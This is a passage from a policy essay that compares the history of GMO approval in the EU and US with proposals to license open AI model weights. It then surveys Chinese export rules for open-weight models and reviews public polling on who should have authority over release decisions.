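5. If the committee reaches no decision, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the member states vote again.
6. If that committee also deadlocks, the Commission may decide alone.

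A first permission lasts at most ten years, according to the European Parliament's *Genetically modified organisms GMOs* (2001). The Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU regulatory framework* notes that GMOs for food or animal feed come under a separate 2003 regulation. Under that regulation, EFSA does the main assessment, but the votes work the same way.

Approval and rejection each require a qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the EU's population. If countries with 45% of the population vote yes, countries with 35% vote no and the rest abstain, neither side has a qualified majority.

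In a document carried by EU Monitor, the Commission acknowledged that member states had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GMO since the 2003 regulation took effect. When they deadlock, the Commission usually approves imports. In one typical case, it allowed a maize and a soybean for food and feed after EFSA had found them as safe as ordinary varieties and both committees had deadlocked (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *The Commission authorises two genetically modified crops*). The European Parliament has repeatedly objected. After another deadlock in July 2023, it argued that the Commission could decline to authorise a GMO that lacked a majority, according to the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2023).

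The Commission has been much more hesitant about letting farmers grow GM crops. The developer of Amflora, a potato grown for industrial starch, applied in 1996, and the Commission approved it in 2010. Three years later an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had not shown its revised draft to the committees. An application to grow a maize called 1507 has been pending since 2001. In 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, too few to reject it under the voting rules, but the Commission never authorised it. A deadlock among governments therefore leads to approval or indefinite delay, depending on what the Commission is willing to take the blame for.

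### The ice-minus dispute

The American system grew out of a fight over releasing genetically modified bacteria. Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that ice forms around, so plants suffer frost damage at temperatures only slightly below freezing. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein and wanted to spray the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on potatoes. A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved the trial in April 1983.

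That September the activist Jeremy Rifkin and several environmental groups sued. The director of the Missouri Botanical Garden supported the suit with a sworn statement that the committee had no ecologist (Coyne, 2023, *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*). In May 1984 a federal judge halted the field trial. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit kept it on hold until NIH assessed its environmental effects, but lifted the judge's wider ban on approving other releases (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985).

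Meanwhile, the company Advanced Genetic Sciences took a similar product to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA (1985) allowed it to spray 2,400 strawberry plants on a fifth of an acre, surrounded by 15 metres of bare soil, and to take samples inside and outside the plot for a year or more. Rifkin's group challenged the permit and lost. But county officials blocked the chosen site, and the EPA fined the company $13,000 for an earlier outdoor test it had not authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. The company sprayed its strawberries on 24 April 1987, and Lindow sprayed his potatoes five days later.

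The bacteria stayed on or near the treated plants, and the experimenters could find none after destroying the plots. Rifkin had warned that nobody could retrieve the bacteria if they spread. Lindow's treated potatoes suffered 80% less frost damage than untreated ones, although he concluded that natural strains without the protein protected plants about as well. The four-year delay therefore did the public rather little harm, but it frightened other companies away from altered microbes.

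The opponents could sue because American law requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major decisions. They had to show only that NIH had not looked carefully enough, not that the bacteria were dangerous. A licensing law for weights could give outsiders a similar right to challenge a careless review, but they would have to bring the challenge before the weights were published. In 2007 a court stopped new planting of a GM alfalfa that the Agriculture Department had approved two years earlier. Farmers had already planted about 220,000 acres, and the judge let them keep growing it.

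### Three agencies

In June 1986 the White House divided oversight of genetically modified organisms among existing agencies. The Agriculture Department checks whether a plant could harm other plants, the EPA reviews plants and microbes that act as pesticides, and the FDA covers food safety, mainly through voluntary consultations. Maize that makes its own insecticide falls under all three agencies.

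The American system rarely deadlocks, because no minister or committee of states votes on the result. Its weakness is the gaps between its agencies. In 2011 the Agriculture Department found that it had no power over a herbicide-resistant lawn grass, because the developer had used no genes or tools from any plant pest. The grass would have behaved the same however the company had made it. Coyne reports that in 1989 a panel of ecologists had recommended judging organisms by their properties and not by the technique used to make them. The EU's training-compute threshold for AI models has the same flaw as the plant-pest rule, because it depends on how a model was made and can miss a distilled one.

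### Approval times and cultivation

Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler (2017) measured approval times in both systems. Jorge Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues (2014), economists at the Agriculture Department, counted American petitions to grow a GM crop without restrictions. The areas in the table come from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes agricultural biotechnology.

| | European Union | United States |
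|---|---|---|
| Average approval time | 1,763 days (1996 to 2015) | 2,467 days (1998 to 2015) |
| Approvals | 58 GMOs for food or feed by April 2015 | 96 of 145 petitions by September 2013 |
| Land planted with GM crops in 2019 | About 112,000 hectares | 71.5 million hectares |

The American figure is longer partly because it includes field trials, which European applicants have usually finished elsewhere. So the EU's procedure isn't unusually slow, at least for imports, and slowness can't explain why American farmers planted more than 600 times as much land with GM crops. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, grows commercially in the EU, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, by the campaign group GMWatch, attributes this to opposition from consumers and the market. Governments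 also played a large part. After a 2015 amendment let member states ban cultivation on their territory, 17 did so, as did parts of two others.

Either delay would be ruinous for an AI developer. A developer that submitted a model for approval in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, would get a decision about now if the review took the European average time.

### Evidence of harm

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2016) found no substantiated evidence that eating approved GM crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. The National Academies committee compared health trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten little of it, and found no pattern suggesting harm. It also found no conclusive evidence that the crops themselves had caused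 environmental problems, but it called weeds that had evolved herbicide resistance a major agricultural problem.

This record doesn't show that approval prevented disasters, because the crops may have been harmless anyway. The evidence for testing is better. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer was developing a soybean with a gene from the Brazil nut. Tests on blood from people with nut allergies showed that the soybean would probably make them ill, and Pioneer abandoned it before any regulator had to refuse it.

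Regulators have been less successful at keeping released organisms where they wanted them. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink maize for animal feed only, because it might cause allergies in people. Two years later testers found it in taco shells, and manufacturers recalled hundreds of products. Federal health officials examined people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. In 2003 wind spread a herbicide-resistant grass from test fields in Oregon, where it was still growing wild more than a decade later. A licence limiting published weights to research use would fail in the same way as StarLink's feed-only approval, but more quickly.

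### Trade disputes and smuggled seed

Between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated an unofficial moratorium and caused "undue delay". It also found that bans in six member states were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel didn't decide whether GM crops were safe or whether the EU could require approval. The EU restarted approvals, but the votes kept deadlocking, which suggests that a trade ruling can make a regulator process applications without making governments agree on them.

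Under the Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, an exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a living GMO meant for release into the environment, such as seed. The importing country then has 270 days to decide. It can refuse even if the scientific evidence is uncertain, and a missed deadline doesn't count as consent. Grain for food, feed or processing goes through a simpler procedure. More than 170 parties have joined, but the United States, the largest grower of GM crops, has not.

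In the late 1990s, while a court case kept GM soybeans illegal in Brazil, farmers in the south smuggled seed in from Argentina. They planted so much that in 2003 the government let them sell the harvest, and Congress legalised the crop two years later. Keeping out model weights would be harder still, because a country would have no fields to inspect or lorries to stop.

### Exemptions for gene-edited plants

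Newer techniques such as CRISPR can make small, precise changes to a plant's own genes, often ones that ordinary breeding could produce. Both governments have tried to exempt such plants from review.

In 2020 the US Agriculture Department issued a rule that exempted some genetically modified plants from regulation and let developers decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. A federal court in California struck the rule down in December 2024 because the department had not adequately explained why it set aside concerns raised by its own experts. The department went back to its older rules.

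The EU changed its law with a regulation adopted on 17 June 2026, which sorts plants made with new genomic techniques into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once public authorities confirm that a plant qualifies, most GMO rules no longer apply to it. The European Commission plans to have detailed criteria for these authorities by 2028, according to its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. A plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). More complex plants fall into category 2. They still need a risk assessment and authorisation, and member states can still ban their cultivation.

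Gene-edited plants remain under the old law until 17 July 2028, when the new rules begin to apply. The new rules don't cover animals or micro-organisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). Slovakia and a group led by German organic plant breeders have already challenged the regulation in the EU's courts, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

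Category 1 is close to a marginal-risk test because it exempts plants that breeders could already produce. A similar exemption could spare most open models from review. But its baseline would be much less stable than conventional breeding, which changes slowly, because each powerful open model raises the level that the next one has to exceed to require review.

### Where the analogy breaks

Coyne lists five questions that ecologists ask about an altered organism before its release. They can be put to model weights too.

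| Question | Altered organism | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Will it survive? | Often not; the ice-minus bacteria disappeared | Yes, while anyone keeps a copy |
| Will it multiply? | Only if it can reproduce outdoors | Yes, perfectly and almost for free |
| Will it spread? | By wind, animals or shipments, usually over months or years | Around the world within minutes |
| Will it pass on its traits? | To related plants or other microbes | To any model that someone merges with it or trains on its output |
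| Will it prove harmful? | Possibly, by accident | Possibly, by accident or because someone wants it to |

Much of a GMO review goes into answering the first four questions. The EPA approved the strawberry trial largely because its data suggested that the altered bacteria would not outcompete natural ones. For model weights, the first four answers are known in advance and are all bad, so a reviewer can rely only on the fifth.

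The safety of an AI model is harder to assess than that of a genetically modified (GM) crop. Herbicide-resistant maize has little use as a weapon, whereas some people will download a model in order to attack a hospital. Users can also alter a model after its release. The EU requires separate approval for a plant that combines two modifications, even if it has already approved each one, but volunteers merge and fine-tune far more open models than any regulator could examine. The good safety record of GM crops is therefore weak evidence that open weights are safe.

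The problem of relying on the applicant's own data also applies to model weights. EFSA mostly judges studies the company ran or paid for. Since 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result unnoticed. A regulator of weights could easily copy this rule.

### What a review of weights could borrow

Staged trials are worth copying, though open weights have no equivalent of a small field trial. Lindow's bacteria went from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to a small fenced plot. Z.AI took GLM-5.3 through similar stages and could have reversed any of them before it published the weights. But giving the weights to a limited group can amount to giving them to everybody, as Meta found with LLaMA, and a hosted trial won't reveal much about what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

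The EU also had good reason to separate the scientific opinion from the political decision, because anyone can read EFSA's assessment of a crop and see that a government voted against its advice. Until 2015, however, a government could ban an approved crop only on health or environmental grounds, so some governments whose voters disliked industrial farming or corporate control of seed presented weak evidence of danger and lost at the WTO. The 2015 amendment let them openly cite land use, farm policy or economic effects. Officials who want to block a model because it would help a foreign rival, or allow one because it would weaken a monopoly, should likewise be able to say so, while testers report only what the model can do.

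Europe's long deadlock drove developers away. BASF, the German company behind Amflora, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012, and Monsanto withdrew most of its applications for cultivation in Europe a year later. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy that they are not allowed to grow. AI developers could leave more easily, and their models would reach Europe anyway. A law on weights should therefore state in advance who decides if a vote is tied, and by what date. The default should be to wait if the model has a proven dangerous ability that no open model yet has. Otherwise, a tie should mean that the developer may publish.

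## Who decides in China

An American or European approval law would bind few developers of the most widely used open models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, and developers have built more than 200,000 other models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The US and the EU can make it harder to sell products based on a Chinese model, but they can't stop a company in China from releasing one.

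Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government certainly has the ability to prevent model weight releases, "whether through legal or other means". It is much less clear how far the government has used that ability.

### Registering a chatbot

China already requires something close to a licence for AI services offered to its own public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That covers almost every general chatbot, and in practice companies wait for registration before launching. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

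A 2024 technical standard indicates what the assessment measures. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. The forbidden material ranges from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The tests do not include fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous to publish.

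Posting weights for download probably doesn't fall under the measures. They apply to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Their definition of a provider includes a company that supplies a model through a programming interface, but doesn't mention one that releases the weights. A regulator could argue that Chinese users can download the weights from domestic sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope, so the developer is offering the technology to them. The more natural reading is that whoever runs a public service with the weights must register.

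The 2024 standard did give developers an indirect reason to register their models. Under it, companies building a service on someone else's model were to use one already registered with the regulator. A developer that wanted Chinese businesses to use its weights therefore had to satisfy the regulator at some point, but not necessarily before posting them for the rest of the world.

### Xi's speech and the safety framework

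On 17 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before, and within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for web programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Xi urged the audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many foreign observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue.

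Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi presented four views on AI, and the one after openness was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, which predates the debate over language model weights. The 2023 measures likewise commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

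China's official guidance on AI risk is more specific about open models. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, adopted version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The framework warns that flaws in an open foundation model spread to the models built on it, and that open release can make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. It also lists the risk that AI will spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But it is not binding, and it gives no official the power to stop a release.

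Beijing has strong reasons to tolerate these risks. Webster points out that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their potential users while also training their next models, and a published model can reach users without running on the companies' own chips. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, likewise attribute official support for open weights to the shortage of computing power. They add that Chinese chipmakers can design their products around open models.

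Some observers expect Beijing to restrict open models once they help dissidents organise. Webster doubts it, partly because the models have some political censorship built into their weights. That reason is weak, since in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. Webster's other reason is more persuasive. Getting online in China involves several identity checks, so an uncensored model would do little to help someone reach a large Chinese audience unnoticed.

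Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. He cites a joint American and British government assessment from July, which found that the leading Chinese models lagged significantly in hacking ability. As the models get better at hacking, Chinese officials will have less reason to stay calm.

### The October export rules

The Chinese government had been discussing restrictions since at least June. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and the options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Reuters reported on a meeting with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI nine days before Xi's speech. At the meeting, officials raised possibilities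 "as far as barring public release" (CNAS, 2026).

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a milder draft proposal, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technology and need a licence to export restricted technology. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

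In August 2020 the ministries added certain technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm along with its American business. This gave the Chinese government a say in a sale that Washington was trying to force.

The new draft's most important provision for open weights is an exception that would give an automatic licence to any company that open-sources restricted AI technology. A ministry spokesperson described this as close to letting a company export as soon as it reports.

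The full transcript, 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), also says the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers.

| How a Chinese company supplies a model | 2023 measures | October 2026 draft, if the model contains restricted technology |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot for the public in China | Security assessment and registration | Not an export |
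| A website, app or programming interface for users abroad | Outside their scope | Not covered |
| A copy on a foreign customer's servers | Outside their scope | Licence needed |
| A copy on the company's own cloud abroad | Outside their scope | Automatic licence possible |
| Weights posted for anyone to download | Probably outside their scope | Automatic licence |
| Weights already public | The operator of any public service in China must register it | Not covered |

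The draft treats public release more leniently than private transfer, as does the public-domain exemption in other countries' export controls. It therefore makes more sense as a way to monitor transfers to foreign companies while Chinese models keep spreading than as a way to prevent misuse.

An automatic licence still gives officials notice before publication, which they lack in the United States and often in Europe. The ministry also says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops, so it could later replace the automatic licence with a real review. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so.

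The prohibited list could matter more. It includes AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it also covers the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. An automatic licence presumably can't make a prohibited export legal. If officials decided that a general model able to write malware counted as malicious-code technology, they could forbid its publication without a new law.

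Moving abroad, as BASF did when Europe delayed approving its crops, would also be a hard way for Chinese developers to escape the rules, because transferring listed technology to a foreign owner is an export that companies now have to register.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

That registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They then report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value of the export. These requirements suit a sale to one customer much better than a public download, which has no particular recipient or destination.

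Even so, companies have apparently registered open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies can keep commercialising "as usual".

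This is the closest thing to a public state decision on a Chinese weight release. It took six days at most, which is too short for a serious safety evaluation of a large model, and nothing in the announcement suggests that officials carried one out. They seem to have recorded the companies' plans and let them proceed.

### What Moonshot and Alibaba chose

Two releases that autumn give a better idea of who decides in practice. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft catalogue appeared. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*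 (December 2026).

Moonshot gave up some performance for safety by filtering the training data, where safeguards are hardest to undo. The previous model had scored 33%. The score rose by 48 percentage points with the filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. An outside body might have accepted that reduction or asked for a much larger one, but none is known to have had the choice.

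Officials may still have influenced Moonshot. The draft catalogue lists AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities as a restricted technology, and the company would have known about the summer's talks from the press. But it must have chosen its training data before 16 October, so it wasn't reacting to the published draft. It may have anticipated what officials wanted, worried about its reputation, or thought the filtering was right.

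In mid-November, by contrast, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept the weights private, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba had attended the July talks on restricting advanced models, so one could suspect that officials had asked it to withhold the weights.

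Money is a simpler explanation. Alibaba sells access to its models through its cloud business, and it kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, before the talks began. Other Chinese laboratories had started withholding their newest weights by April 2026. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites the newsletter ChinaTalk's view that these laboratories could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

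Moonshot published a strong hacking model, and about twelve days later Alibaba withheld a general one. The companies' different businesses explain these decisions better than state control over frontier releases does. Moonshot is a start-up that gains users and attention from open releases, while Alibaba has a large cloud business to protect. If the Chinese state were choosing, it would be hard to explain why it allowed the first release and blocked the second.

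### No documented veto

There is no documented case of Chinese officials blocking a particular weight release or ordering a company to make one. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be in a country where companies can sue their regulators and talk freely to reporters. Chinese officials often steer companies through private conversations. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that trouble with those chips had delayed the model. A company that dropped a release after a similar conversation would have little reason to announce it.

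It is therefore safer to draw conclusions from the releases that happened, as Webster does, than from the lack of known vetoes. Officials could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently did not consider publishing them an unacceptable risk. The same reasoning applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far better at hacking than its predecessor and which Moonshot published while companies were already registering exports.

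Those who forecast a change expect this tolerance to have a limit. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Later that month, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. In August, Cheung and Wang had expected three tiers, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to a security review and the most sensitive ones kept for domestic use.

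The draft supports these forecasts only in part. It creates a category of technology barred from leaving China, much like Cheung and Wang's top tier, but it requires no security review for open frontier models and gives them the easiest route of all. The evidence supports little more than a "potential shift". In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) had similarly found that state support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

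A Chinese ban on releasing weights would not affect those already published. But the strongest new open weights would then probably come from companies such as Meta and Mistral, so the authority of American and European regulators would matter more.

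## Public opinion and the question of legitimacy

A company in Hangzhou or San Francisco that publishes a model's weights exposes people all over the world to the model's risks, and almost none of them had a say in the decision. Even if the company judged every release correctly, those people could fairly ask what gave it the right to decide. Philosophers treat this as a question of legitimacy, which is separate from competence. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it if the patient refuses.

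### Consent, procedure and accountability

A body has a stronger claim to decide on releases if the people exposed to the risk have consented to its authority, at least through representatives they elected. Its procedure should also be fair and open, with published criteria, a hearing for both sides and stated reasons. The body should be accountable, so that someone can penalise or replace it after a bad decision.

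| Candidate | Consent of those at risk | Fair and open procedure | Accountability for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | None; most potential victims are not even customers | The company sets its own criteria and decides in private | Lawsuits and lost customers, up to what the company can pay |
| A board, trust or safety committee | None; the company or the sitting members choose it | Written powers, but mostly confidential decisions | The company may replace members; the public cannot |
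| An expert panel | Little, unless the public helps to choose members | Good if it publishes reasons and dissents | Members can lose their seats and reputations |
| The US government | From American voters only | Good under a law with criteria, deadlines and appeals; poor in the June 2026 export letter | Voters, Congress and the courts |
| The EU AI Office | From EU voters, indirectly | Published rules and a right to respond, but private negotiations | The Court of Justice can annul decisions, and the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission |
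| Chinese regulators | No competitive elections at home, and no say for foreigners | Published drafts for comment, but also private guidance | Mainly to superiors in the government and party |
| An international body | From governments, some of them unelected | Depends on its treaty; diplomats often bargain in private | Weak; member states can withdraw or stop paying |

No candidate passes all three tests. Developers do worst on consent, but governments don't do very well either. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and EU residents between 5% and 6%, so even a perfectly democratic decision in Washington or Brussels would mostly affect people who had no vote on it. An international body could represent more of those people, but voters would find it much harder to remove its officials after a mistake.

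Accountability is less useful for weight release decisions than in most of politics, because voting out a government that approved a disastrous release doesn't undo the release. A fair procedure before publication therefore matters more than penalties afterwards.

### Who counts as affected

A common democratic principle is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For weight releases, that means almost everyone alive. The philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly every political decision.

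Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that being affected by a decision does not by itself entitle anyone to a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice matters greatly to all of them, but they don't get to vote on whom she marries. The example works because none of the suitors has a right to marry her. People arguably have a right not to have serious danger imposed on them, so people endangered by a model release have a better claim to a say than the suitors do.

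People also lose when someone withholds a useful model, as the companies that defend open weights point out. A clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own machines might be worse off after a decision not to release a model's weights, and never learn why.

How much such losses matter depends partly on who causes them. A developer that keeps its own weights private takes nothing from the clinic, but a government that forbids a willing developer to share them interferes with both and owes both a hearing and an explanation. The clinic therefore has a good claim to be heard when an outside body might block a release, but a much weaker claim to make a developer publish its weights.

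### The closest polls

No published poll appears to ask who should decide whether a developer may release a model's weights. The nearest question about open release comes from a September 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that, according to TIME, advocates "a more cautious path". The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it, which leaves about three in ten who took neither side. The poll predates most of the capable open models, so opinion may have changed.

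Later surveys deal with testing and authority. *AI Toplines* (2026) comes from the same advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute. The polling company Verasight conducted its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) while Anthropic's Fable 5 was switched off. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) uses a survey panel run by the research organisation RAND.

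| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy group) | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely US voters | Should government safety review before release be voluntary, or should companies be "required to submit" their most advanced models? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026; 1,690 US adults | Should the federal government have authority to block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk"? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
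| Verasight | The same | Who should "generally have the final say" in safety disputes? | The government 49%, AI companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | 2025; US adults | Who should run safety tests before release? (More than one answer allowed) | Independent experts 72%, the government 48%, each company 37% |
| Sargent and colleagues, for RAND | March–April 2025; 2,000 US adults | As AI systems become more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" came first; most of the rest chose a multinational or public-private partnership |

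The 81% probably overstates support for a government veto. Respondents had no "not sure" option, and the question assumes that a risk has already been found, without specifying who found it or how large it is. The question about who should have the final say is more informative because respondents could say they were unsure, and a third did.

RAND's question is a poor fit for open weights, since nobody manages or operates all the copies of a published model. Still, the answers suggest that people who want oversight often don't know whom to trust with it. In the same survey, 78% rated monitoring the most capable systems at least six out of ten for importance.

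### How the options change the answers

In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% preferred the ban, but only 21% of the same sample preferred it to mandatory safety measures for advanced models, so a campaigner could quote either figure.

The answer options also affect the results. When asked to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards, 62% of the institute's respondents chose the government and 24% chose the companies. Gallup let people name more than one rule-maker, and Vigers and Lall report that companies working together (53%) drew about as much support as the government (54%).

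Polls that offer a longer list of possible overseers tend to find no clear favourite. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults that found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. Overall, 18% chose an industry coalition, but 29% of daily AI users did. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) likewise describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate.

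Some poll questions are leading. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll commissioned for a group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters of both parties agreed that the American public, and not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. Few people would side with the billionaires, and a legislator can't tell from the result whether the public should decide through Congress, a regulator or a jury.

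Support for a policy can depend on who proposes it. In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight asked respondents about a senator's proposal to transfer 50% of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told half of them that the senator was Bernie Sanders. Naming him cut Republican support from 59% to 48%. Support for a licensing bill could fall similarly once voters learned who wrote it.

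### Trusting a government and giving it authority

Americans have little confidence in the government or AI companies, the two most obvious candidates to make these decisions. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* reported that 39% of 2,140 adults polled in September said neither political party could be trusted to handle AI well (Labow, 2026).

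Yet far more of Verasight's respondents gave the final say to the government than to companies. People may separate the right to decide from the ability to decide well, and the party figures offer some support for this. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were almost equally likely to favour the government on Verasight's general question. But when respondents were asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge one particular model, Republicans, whose party held the White House, were the group most likely to trust the government. Pew also found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. Confidence in officials thus seems to depend partly on which party is in power, while views about who has the right to decide may be steadier.

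A simpler explanation is that Verasight offered only two candidates and people picked the one they disliked less. Gallup also offered independent experts, and respondents preferred them for testing by a wide margin. That is encouraging for expert panels, although people who want experts to run tests may not want them to hold a veto. Some people might not see a panel of scientists as neutral either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

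People also distinguish between parts of the government. In a November 2025 poll of 1,978 registered voters by TechNet, an industry group, 49% wanted Congress to decide AI policy and 17% wanted the president to. By that standard, a licence created by Congress would be more legitimate than an export letter from the Commerce Department. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of adults wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to, and the remaining third were unsure.

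### Opinion outside the United States

People's trust in their own governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys covering more than 30 countries, finds that this trust is highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe.

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share who did was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Many of the countries were European, which probably helped the EU. Even so, an American regulator that decided on releases for the whole world would lack the confidence of most people abroad. Americans are fairly open to sharing the task. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety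 standards and 26% opposed it.

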